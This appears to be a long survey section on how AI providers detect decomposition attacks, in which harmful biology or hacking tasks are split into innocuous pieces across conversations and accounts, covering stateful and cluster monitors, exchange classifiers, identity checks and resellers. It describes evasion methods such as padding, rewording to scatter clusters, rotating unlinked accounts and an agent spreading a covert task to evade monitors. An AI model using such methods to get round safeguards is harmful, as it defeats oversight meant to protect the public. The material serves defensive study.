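Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48% of the parts. Jailbreaks did better on Gemini, which already answered most questions. The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

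Some of the improvement in the table comes from working through a question in steps. When Qwen answered its own sub-questions without help from a stronger model, it scored between 28% and 33%. Compared with those scores, access to GPT-5 added about 17 to 23 percentage points.

For the second half of the benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested whether monitors could distinguish parts of these questions from parts of ordinary biology and security questions that models answer freely. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

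| Monitor | What it judges | AUC for decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of the attack | One request | 0.76 |
| The same trained Llama Guard 3 | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

Llama Guard is a small model built to classify harmful text. It was better at detecting jailbreaks, with an AUC of 0.71 as released and 0.89 after further training.

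In the last two comparisons, memory helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, presumably because the larger model was better at working out how the requests fitted together. The monitor scores each request and keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious ones, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a model reads the saved ones together and decides whether to block the user. Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that read only the most recent requests, fewer than 100. That worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out of view by sending enough harmless ones.

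Keeping the most suspicious requests makes both spacing and padding less effective, because neither removes an old request from the record. A long padded history can still fill part of the record with irrelevant material, because each harmless request has some chance of looking suspicious. False positives also rose considerably for every monitor tested, and the provider must keep the text of people's most sensitive questions indefinitely.

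Even with an AUC of 0.86, the monitor would be a poor basis for automatic bans. If the scores for harmful and harmless users followed normal distributions with the same spread, it would have to flag about 25% of harmless users to catch 80% of harmful ones. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 100 of which were misusing the service, that would mean roughly 250,000 false flags and 80 correct ones.

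Results in actual use should be better than that, because the harmless users in the test all asked about sensitive biology or security, which most customers never do.

### Monitors that read a growing conversation

A provider can look for decomposition without building a history of each user if all the parts arrive in one conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han et al., 2025) describes tests of monitors that judge each new request together with those before it. The tasks covered question answering, image generation and the use of an AI model as an agent. Without a monitor, splitting the tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

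A small model with carefully written instructions, used as a monitor, defended successfully in 93% of cases, better than the reasoning model o3-mini in the same role. Yueh-Han and colleagues report that using the small model reduced cost by 90% and delay by 50%, and that the monitor remained effective when they inserted unrelated tasks among the harmful ones.

The 93% can't be compared directly with the AUC of 0.86, because the tasks and measures differ. The conversation monitor's task was probably also easier, because its input contained the pieces in order and close together, while the user-level monitor had to detect them among as many as 400 requests from separate conversations.

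Rereading the whole conversation at each new request takes a lot of computation when conversations are long. Over n requests of equal length, a monitor that does this reads n(n + 1)/2 requests in total, while one that judges each request separately reads n. That is 10 requests instead of 4 in a four-request conversation, and 5,050 instead of 100 in a 100-request conversation. The user-level monitor avoids this growth because it never reads more than 30 saved requests at a time.

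A user can evade a conversation monitor by splitting harmful work across several conversations, as the criminals in Cisco's report did. The user-level monitor would still connect those conversations if they came from one account. Using several accounts can evade both monitors, just as it can evade a per-account usage limit, although Brown and colleagues argue that rotating accounts may itself look unusual.

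### Does the attacker need the protected model?

Decomposition may matter less than these results imply if the person who splits the task lacks the skill to combine the answers. On a multiple-choice test, combining them only means picking one of four options. Building something in a laboratory also takes equipment, practical skill and the ability to notice mistakes.

A 2025 study tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Recent stories*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the study's transcripts to find out why the models had not helped. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only obstacle. This is reassuring about the models of 2025 but less so about later ones, which may give fewer wrong answers. In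 hacking, by contrast, a computer can do the whole task, and gpt-oss-120b supplied the planning in the experiments described earlier.

The opposite objection is that an attacker with a good enough open model doesn't need the protected one. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with larger open models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, although the margin of error was about six points. Help from Gemini 2.5 raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by 20 points and Qwen3-235B's by 12.

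Two other open models, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B, gained more, mainly because they had refused many of the questions when asked directly. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals with modest extra training, so those gains overstate how much the protected models added.

The way the questions were selected also supports this objection. Three models had to agree on each answer, and two of them, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, were open. The test therefore contains only questions that open models could already answer, and it can't show how much a protected model would add on harder ones. The answers were also assumed to be correct because the three models agreed, but all three could have made the same mistake.

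Brown and colleagues reply that a protected service can still be useful to an attacker whose own model is just as capable. The provider may run its model 100 times faster than the attacker could, or connect it to tools and private data. This is plausible for long hacking tasks that require many attempts, but less convincing for a task that needs four answers, because waiting a few minutes longer for each would hardly matter.

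## Monitoring that combines evidence across accounts

A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account can't connect the pieces of a job spread over twenty accounts. A monitor can instead group requests from different accounts by their content. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes one that does this while requests are still arriving. The paper's lead author, Davis Brown, also led the decomposition benchmark.

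### From single scores to a cluster total

The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request with the conversation so far and scores its suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
2. A second model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the average vector of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests from all users. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
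4. The monitor adds up the k highest suspicion scores in the cluster.
5. If the sum passes a limit, another language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

A request that looks suspicious by itself, but not enough for an outright refusal, also goes to this last model. The rule for a cluster is

flag the cluster if s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k > T

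where s₁ to s_k are its highest scores. T is still a static threshold, which the researchers set using separate data. But the unit of account is now a cluster instead of a user, and the measure is suspicion instead of volume.

In an invented example, suppose k is 5, T is 2.5 and the service refuses any single request that scores above 0.8. Five accounts each send one piece of a job, and each piece scores 0.55. The service wouldn't refuse any of these requests individually, but their scores add up to 2.75, which is above T. Adding a sixth account wouldn't help the attacker avoid detection. They would have to make the pieces look more innocent or less alike. A job with only four pieces is harder to catch, because their scores would need to average more than 0.625 unless other suspicious requests were already in the cluster.

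Adding up only the highest scores keeps popular topics from passing the limit through volume alone. Ten thousand harmless requests that score 0.01 each would total 100, but the top five total 0.05.

Even so, large clusters contain more high scores by chance. If one harmless request in 1,000 scores above 0.5, a cluster of 1,000 harmless requests has about a 0.4% chance of containing the five such scores needed to pass the limit, and a cluster of 10,000 has a 97% chance. On a large service, a limit that suits a small one would therefore send most popular topics to the reviewing model, unless old scores expire or the limit rises with cluster size.

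Clustering also makes the search practical. If a million earlier requests form 5,000 clusters, the monitor compares each new request with 5,000 clusters instead of a million requests.

### Results on simulated traffic

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 distributed hacking attacks carried out by gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2, the pairing described earlier. They hid the attacks among records of legitimate coding agent use and web chats, and repeated the test five times with different legitimate traffic. The standard and stateful monitors both used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as judge.

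| Legitimate conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser setting | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, looser setting | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Recall here is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, so 65.8% doesn't mean it stopped two-thirds of the harmful requests. The last two rows show the largest benefit. To catch 85% of attacks, the standard monitor had to refuse about twice as many legitimate conversations.

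The stateful monitor also reduced the time to detection by about 32%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Some of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks rather than detecting them sooner, because the measure counts a missed attack at its full length. In that comparison, the standard monitor caught 68.3% of attacks and the stateful one caught 85.0%.

For about 99% of requests, the extra delay was negligible. The rest had to wait for the reviewing model.

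These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. All the attacks came from one system, which may make their pieces more alike than those of attacks by different people. The legitimate traffic was mostly ordinary programming and web use, while the test policy treated security exercises as misuse. A real service has students and professionals doing those exercises, and the reviewing model's instructions include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. Real misuse is also likely to be much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the researchers say that the monitor's advantage narrows as legitimate traffic grows.

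### Two months of attempts to evade it

Six people, including some of the paper's authors, spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally couldn't. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs and found two general weaknesses:

- Superficial changes of wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review.
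- Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms about later users.

The researchers responded by matching each request to several related clusters instead of one. They also removed duplicates and ranked the saved requests by suspicion, so that the reviewing model would get the strongest evidence. This should help with both problems, but attackers still have an incentive to make the pieces look different from each other. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

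The attackers also found that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try variations of it from one account after another. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first but soon levelled off.

Work on AI agents that pursue hidden goals supports the same conclusion. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports that Hills and colleagues (2026) found an agent could spread a covert task over several code submissions and evade monitors that were simply given more history. Only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

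### A test by other researchers

Sun and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test when they built their own version of the cluster monitor for their study of unlinked accounts. They allowed it to block at most 0.5% of ordinary requests and at most 1% of a more difficult group, legitimate requests for the same functions that an attacker requests when splitting up a task. The monitor could stay within both limits only by blocking nothing, and every attack succeeded.

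The suspicion scores distinguished requests for those functions from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.97. But once the researchers removed a giveaway phrase from the legitimate requests, the AUC for distinguishing them from an attacker's requests was 0.50, no better than chance. A cluster may therefore show that many people are asking about parts of a hacking tool, but not whether one person will assemble the parts.

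This was an adaptation rather than a replication. Its judge was a very small model that read at most four earlier requests and the first 400 characters of each. Sun and colleagues had planned to use a larger judge but rejected it because of the cost. Their caps were also stricter than the 1.47% in the original results. The test doesn't refute those results, but it suggests that they depend on how many legitimate users ask for the same things as the attacker.

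*TwinGate* (2026) takes a similar approach to traffic that can't be traced to users. It looks for earlier requests with the same apparent intent and applies its decision on one to the others. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it too blocked nothing when kept within the caps. Settings that met only the cap on the difficult group blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

### What to do with 14,700 false alarms

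At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse 14,700 of every million legitimate conversations. If there were also 100 harmful conversations and the monitor refused them all, fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct. The 1.47% rate already includes the reviewing model's decision, so a provider that wants fewer mistakes needs a further check.

Suppose the provider treats each of the 14,700 as a flag and sends it to a stronger model, which clears 95% of the false ones. People then have 735 left to read, which takes about 120 hours at ten minutes each. If the stronger model also wrongly clears 10% of the real attacks, recall falls from 65.8% to about 59%. These figures are invented, but losing about seven points of recall seems reasonable if it spares almost 14,000 customers.

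Another reason for caution with clusters is that the monitor may refuse an innocent customer's request partly because strangers have asked for similar things. The customer can't explain the strangers' behaviour, and the provider can't show the customer the evidence without revealing other people's conversations.

The argument for automatic refusal is that an attack may be over before anyone reads the flag, and stolen data can't be recalled. But the refusal also has to come at the right moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests 17 monitor configurations, each judging a single run of an agent, and gives a monitor credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The best configuration distinguished decomposition attacks from harmless runs with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 were poor at flagging those attacks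 at the right time.

A provider could compromise by pausing only the actions that would be hard to undo, such as running code against an outside system, until the stronger model has checked the flag. A short pause disrupts an honest customer's work much less than a refusal, and it still prevents the attacker from finishing during the review.

### Clustering and summarising after the event

A monitor that doesn't have to return a result within seconds can analyse more data. Anthropic's *Clio* groups millions of past conversations without requiring staff to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, describes Clio's main stages. A language model summarises what each user wanted, leaving out personal details. The system then clusters the summaries, discards clusters with few conversations or users (for example, fewer than 50 conversations),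 and uses another model to check the cluster descriptions for private information.

The minimum cluster size protects individuals but also hides small operations. A task split into four requests would disappear at this stage unless many other people had asked for something similar. With these protections, the method is better suited to finding large campaigns and new kinds of misuse than to finding one careful attacker.

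Anthropic uses a second method, hierarchical summarization, to examine individual users in more depth. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) that a model reduces each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can write a report on the user's overall activity that rates the potential harm and cites particular exchanges. If a reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others.

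This makes it possible to recognise a click farm like the one described earlier. The summarising model can also flag harms that its instructions don't specifically mention, as it did in one case with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an exchange was harmful. A report based on 300 summaries could rest on about a dozen inaccurate ones, so the reviewer has good reason to check the original exchanges. Sumers and colleagues call the overall reports highly reliable but don't publish a recall or false positive rate for them. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful activity they had found was a limited amount of advertising spam.

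The usual report covers one user, so it would miss a job divided among several accounts. But the method doesn't require grouping by user. A provider could produce the same kind of report for a suspicious cluster, or for all accounts that share a payment card, so that an analyst reads one document instead of hundreds of conversations.

### Classifiers that read a whole exchange

Combined evidence from different accounts is only as reliable as the individual scores behind it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system in which one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer. Attackers could evade these classifiers by scattering a harmful question through a long harmless prompt, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question.

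Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together while the model is writing the answer. This took about 50% more computing than the previous system. To reduce this, they added a first stage in which a simple classifier examines internal signals that the protected model already produces and passes only suspicious exchanges to a separate language model.

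In a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of it for a second check, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. The older 2025 system had refused 0.38%. The new system used about 3.5% as much computing as the researchers' version of the older design.

Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newer design is therefore probably an improvement, but this is not certain, especially since everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic.

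An exchange classifier can recognise a harmful request split into pieces within one prompt, because the pieces come together in the answer, but it has no access to pieces in another conversation. On a service that also monitors clusters, the classifier's scores could replace the ones used in the first step of the stateful monitor.

### What OpenAI has deployed

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated as having critical hacking capability. OpenAI says it improved the safeguards' ability to use context from other conversations. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring systems read more context. In a passage on self-harm and violence, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations.

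Both descriptions could apply to a system that keeps a separate history for each user, so they are not evidence that OpenAI combines requests from different accounts. *Path to Astra* gives no detection or false alarm rates for this monitoring either. It warns that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

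Adjusting refusals to an account's risk is still useful because it lets a provider act on weak evidence. An account that exceeds a limit might lose help with the most dangerous hacking tasks for a week but keep everything else. A wrongly flagged user who doesn't do security work, such as an accountant, would probably never notice, but a security researcher would.

### A layered design for an AI provider

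A provider could combine these methods with the limits from earlier sections as follows.

| Layer | What it measures | What passing the limit should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | Harm in one exchange | Refuse that exchange and save its score |
| Volume limit per account | Requests per day, with a lower limit for new accounts | Ask the customer about the use and postpone any increase in their allowance |
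| Running total per account | Sensitive requests over days or weeks | Start keeping the text and prepare a usage report |
| Cluster limit | The highest suspicion scores among similar requests from all accounts | Pause risky actions while a stronger model reads the requests together |
| Offline clustering | Growth of unusual patterns over months | Have an analyst investigate and reset the other limits |

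Of the five, only the exchange classifier should refuse anything automatically, since it evaluates the exchange itself and has a low refusal rate. None of the limits should close an account without human review. Ordinary rate limits would remain in place.

The volume limit should be loose enough that few honest customers reach it. It will catch careless heavy users such as Zhipu and force careful ones to use more accounts. The cumulative sum applied to sensitive requests can catch users who stay below the daily limit for weeks.

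The cluster limit applies when each account looks ordinary and only the group is unusual. The volume limit makes it more effective. Someone who sends 10,000 similar requests from one account can be detected without a cluster monitor, and dividing the requests among 100 accounts to avoid the volume limit leaves 100 apparently unrelated customers asking for much the same thing. The reviewing model in Brown's design gives more weight to similarity between separate sessions than to repetition within one.

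The cluster limit needs the most maintenance because, as a service grows, clusters will exceed it by chance more often. The provider should regularly recalibrate the limit on its own traffic, check separately how often it flags groups such as security researchers, and keep auditing some accounts at random.

The design works only partly for customers whose contracts forbid the provider from keeping any text. The provider can still run the exchange classifier and, where the contract allows, keep counts and perhaps vectors and scores, but the reviewing model would have no earlier requests to read. The provider could reasonably offer such contracts only to customers whose identity and business it has checked, or withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the others.

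A small provider may not be able to afford all five layers. It could start with the exchange classifier and a volume limit, then run offline clustering once a week on the highest-scoring exchanges. This would detect a distributed campaign days late, which is tolerable for distillation or spam because the harm builds gradually. It would be too late for an attack that takes an afternoon, so a provider whose model can carry out such attacks has a much stronger reason to pay for real-time cluster monitoring.

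## Unlinked accounts and what identity checks can do

A provider has to know which accounts belong to the same person before it can tell whether one person will assemble the pieces that a cluster monitor has found. Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI services existed, in networks that anyone could join under as many names as they liked.

### One person or many

In a peer-to-peer network, computers share work without a central operator. The network might store a file on three computers in case one is faulty or hostile, but this doesn't protect the file if the same person runs all three. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a network can't reliably tell many participants from one participant with many names.

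Two accounts can prove that they belong to different people only by doing something that one person couldn't do alone. The network could give each account a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, but someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten people. And unless everyone solves the puzzle at the same time, one computer can solve puzzles one after another and collect any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because if three members are enough to approve a new account, someone with three accounts can approve as many more as they want.

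Many website sign-up checks don't stop one person from opening several accounts, because that person can confirm a different email address for each. A refundable deposit would be harder to reuse because the money stays tied up while the account is open. At $50 per account, 100 accounts would tie up $5,000, though that would hardly deter a well-funded lab.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* cites Douceur for the view that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The certifying authority has to give each person exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and cancel identities that are lost or stolen. An AI provider can ask for a passport instead of building such an authority itself.

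### Two worlds that look the same

Sun and colleagues apply the identity problem to decomposition. They define a linkable group as a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance through a shared account or payment card. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers all reach one party. The two often differ. One attacker's coalition may span ten accounts that the service can't connect, while a reseller's single account may contain many coalitions.

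Suppose three new accounts ask for pieces A, B and C of a hacking tool. They could belong to three developers who each need one piece for their own work, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the text, timing and network addresses are the same in both cases, a monitor that sees only requests has to treat them the same way, so it must either refuse at least one honest developer or let the attack through.

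A better classifier wouldn't change this, because similarity scores, summaries and the model's draft answers all derive from the same requests and so are the same in both cases.

Sun and colleagues then calculate the best possible result for an imaginary monitor that understands every request perfectly and remembers everything. It can stop a task by refusing just one of the pieces. Because it can't pick out the attacker's request for that piece, it has to refuse everyone's, so it chooses the piece that the fewest honest users want. If D honest requests ask for that piece, and the provider accepts B wrongful refusals on average, the lowest success rate it can force on an attacker with one attempt is

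attack success = 1 − B/D

or zero if B is larger than D. Suppose 100 honest requests ask for the four pieces of a task, split 40, 30, 20 and 10. Stopping the attack for certain means refusing the last 10. A provider that will wrongly refuse only 1% of the 100 can afford to do this one time in ten, so the attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

In the data Sun and colleagues collected, complete protection would require refusing 17.5% of the legitimate requests for the same functions. With wrongful refusals capped at 1%, the ideal monitor could guarantee only about a 6% chance of stopping any given task.

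### When legitimate users are recognisable

The trade-off is much better if honest users keep returning in groups that the service recognises, while the attacker always uses a new account. The monitor can then refuse new accounts one necessary piece of each task and still give it to recognised users. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every attack and wrongly refused only 0.8% of the matched legitimate requests.

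Repeated attempts remove this advantage. A refused attacker tries again through another new account, so the monitor has to keep refusing newcomers. Honest newcomers also try again, so wrongful refusals increase with the number of attempts. Under a 1% cap, the attacker's success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

These percentages depend on counting refused requests. Sun and colleagues also work out the trade-off when each honest user counts once, and only if all their attempts fail, and the ideal monitor then does no worse as attempts increase. The favourable case therefore still applies to a provider willing to turn some newcomers away completely, but not to one that refuses newcomers only some of the time, because a persistent attacker eventually gets through.

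### The test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues compared ten policies, including no monitor at all, to see how real monitors compare with the ideal one. They used their 91 programming tasks and 11,393 matched legitimate requests. A matched request asks for the same function as one of the attacker's pieces, and its answer passed the same automatic tests, but nobody combines it with the other pieces. An acceptable policy had to stay within the earlier caps of 1% for matched requests and 0.5% for unrelated traffic.

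The table shows results for a single attempt on the main evaluation tasks. The last row is a reference that uses information no service has, and it is not one of the ten policies.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Best real monitor within both caps | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Most protective real monitor, over the cap | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of every request, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
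| Exact knowledge of every request, one record per linkable group | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

Interpreting every request perfectly barely helps in the fifth row, and in the fourth it stops the attacks only by refusing many other users. Only the monitor with data on where the answers go stops the attacks without refusing anyone else.

On 11 more task families that the monitors had never seen, with both caps in force and the highest density of matched requests, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always on the second. In another set-up, two monitors cut success on the first attempt to 9% and zero, but a second attempt raised both figures to about 99%.

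### How realistic the assumptions are

The theory assumes that an attacker can open any number of unlinked accounts. Real campaigns have often left links, such as shared payment methods, and the assumption no longer holds once a monitor finds one. The result is a warning about careful attackers, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

It also doesn't penalize repeated attempts. Suppose a task needs four pieces, and a monitor refuses 70% of all requests for them, chosen at random. An attacker has a 0.8% chance of getting all four with one attempt per piece, 48% with five, and 89% with ten. Someone who opens a new account for every attempt will need about 13 accounts on average, which costs about $67 at $5 each. If each attempt needed a verified identity at $300 (an invented price), the total would be about $4,000, which might deter a fraudster but not an intelligence agency.

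Another assumption is that the service never sees what happens to the answers. This fits a customer who copies code from a chat window, but it fits less well when an AI agent runs the code on the provider's own machines, where the provider may be able to see which outside systems the agent contacts. The provider could then link two accounts whose agents attack the same company. Sun and colleagues accept that their result does not cover trustworthy records of execution.

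A monitor's effectiveness also depends on how many legitimate requests resemble the attacker's. When the 11 new families had only one matched legitimate request for each of the attacker's, instead of about twelve, one monitor reduced the attacker's success rate to 40% on the first attempt, though it rose to 84% by the fifth. A provider therefore has a better chance of preventing misuse of functions that few honest customers want. It might also accept more wrongful refusals when the possible harm is severe. But with wrongful refusals capped at 10%, 60% of attacks in these families still succeeded against the best monitor, even with its settings chosen afterwards to suit those tasks.

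These results all come from synthetic tasks. A language model wrote the matched requests by moving pieces of the attacker's task into innocent settings, so the two kinds of request are unusually similar. Public data don't show how closely real customers' requests resemble an attacker's, or how often people combine answers from several accounts.

### Checking who customers are

A government ID can link accounts whose requests show no connection. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the checks that some customers must pass to use certain models and features. A person shows a physical ID, sometimes takes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. A business gives its legal name and address, and OpenAI may compare these with official registers. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for ID too, and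 makes no exceptions.

The rule on duplicates used to be looser. When OpenAI announced organisation checks in 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Singh (2025). A person with one ID could therefore have verified about four organisations a year.

Anthropic is introducing identity checks for a few uses, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It may ask customers for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. An outside company, Persona, examines the ID and selfie. Businesses also supply a registration number. Anthropic's instructions mention no limit on how many accounts one person can verify. Without such a limit, an ID check shows that a customer is real but not that two customers are different people.

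When a provider enforces one account per person, a banned user can't return the next day with a new email address. Each refused or suspicious request therefore risks an account that the user can't easily replace.

But an ID shows who opened an account, not who uses it. An organiser can pay recruits to verify accounts, as smurfing groups paid people to buy cold medicine, and a registered shell company may pass a business check. OpenAI also lets customers who fail its ID check keep their existing access, so the check has no effect on a task whose pieces can all be done with models that don't require verification.

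Payment cards are weaker evidence that accounts belong to the same person. One person can hold several cards, and a family or an office may share one, so a monitor that treats each card as one person will fail to link some accounts that belong together and will wrongly link others that belong to different people.

### Verified access for sensitive work

A provider can limit ID checks to the riskiest uses. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, does this for hacking. Approved users get fewer refusals on defensive work. The programme has two levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, while Red is for businesses and covers more capable models. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risk, and buying a subscription doesn't guarantee approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval on top of Red.

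Anthropic made a similar decision for a whole model when it first gave a preview of Mythos only to selected partners, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Verified access resembles the favourable case in the theory, because the provider can identify the professionals who need sensitive answers. If they send 90% of the legitimate requests for some function, the provider can refuse that function to everyone else and wrongly refuse only 10% of legitimate requests, rather than all of them as it would by refusing every user. Staying within the 1% cap would require at least 99% of legitimate requests to come from verified users.

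That might be achievable for writing attack code, which few people outside the security industry need. It's much less likely for the pieces of a decomposed task, because those are ordinary functions that a stateless monitor would allow. Requiring a passport for ordinary programming help would exclude a great many people to stop very few. Verified access is therefore a reasonable way to handle requests that are sensitive in themselves, but it can be only a small part of the defense against decomposition.

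### Resellers and stolen credentials

Someone who rents an account can avoid the identity checks for opening one. Okta found services that sold AI access at discounts of 70% to 90%, accepted cryptocurrency and often asked for no personal details. Some customers just want a lower price, and others live in China, where American companies don't offer their models. Stricter checks may send more of these people to resellers, and the added traffic would make an attacker's requests harder to spot.

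One reseller, Poison Claude, had 881 users. It advertised that it used the free credits that cloud companies give new customers, such as $100 from Amazon, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token. At those rates, a $100 credit brings in $5 to $15, so opening a new account is profitable only if it costs less than that.

One cheap remedy may therefore be to delay free credits until a customer has passed a check or paid a few bills. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters used most often. Start-ups had the most to gain, since Anthropic offers them $25,000 to $100,000 in free credits.

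A waiting period is less effective on its own. Someone who opens 20 accounts on the same day can use all of them after a single 30-day wait. A reseller with a stock of old accounts doesn't wait at all. The delay mainly hurts people who didn't plan ahead, including honest customers with a deadline.

Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a sign-in credential stored on a device, and reports that it hasn't yet seen one used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while most services don't require them. Passkeys may stop software from opening thousands of accounts, though Okta concedes that they won't stop a determined person from opening accounts by hand.

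Stolen credentials bypass identity checks because the genuine customer has already passed them. Such credentials are plentiful. Anthropic describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

OpenAI has responded by requiring individuals in Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key, which is harder to steal remotely than a password. OpenAI says existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that these users also have to pass a government ID check.

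Security keys protect people who sign in, but software usually connects with an API key, a line of text that anyone can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key doesn't work from anywhere else. Okta suggests replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire quickly. This would have helped against the thieves who used a stolen key for three weeks, unless they had also stolen the secret the software uses to request new tokens.

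A verified customer could still pass on other people's requests, so OpenAI forbids resale and any use of Daybreak for outside customers. Enforcing these rules raises the original problem again, because OpenAI has to tell whether requests come from one user or several.

### Privacy and exclusion

An identity check connects a person's legal name to an account that may hold questions about their health, politics or work. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some Claude users were worried about how long their data would be kept and for what purpose. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images, that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as for an appeal, and that it doesn't train its models on them. Persona may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. Keeping the ID images separate from the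 conversations reduces the damage from a break-in at either company, but it doesn't protect a dissident from a valid legal demand, which Anthropic says it will obey.

Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible defences. An issuer would check a passport once and give the holder a digital token. An AI service could then recognise a second sign-up by the same person without learning their name. This would protect privacy, but it would not prevent the use of recruits, because the holder could still sell or lend the token.

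Some honest users can't pass identity checks. OpenAI rejects expired IDs, scans and digital driving licences, and accepts documents only from supported countries. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and independent researchers can't apply for Red. These restrictions most affect people who defend small organisations in poorer countries, where there may be no large security firm to apply on their behalf.

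Identity checks also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access while correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed check or explain why it failed. An unexplained refusal is tolerable when it affects a minor feature, but much harder to justify when the customer's job depends on the tool.

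### Sharing indicators between companies

An AI provider may hold only part of the evidence about an account. When a reseller uses Claude through Amazon or Google, the cloud company has the sign-up and payment records. Okta reported the resellers it found to Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and also to Cloudflare, which carried some of the resellers' web traffic. Cloudflare put a warning in front of one site and declined to act against a related one.

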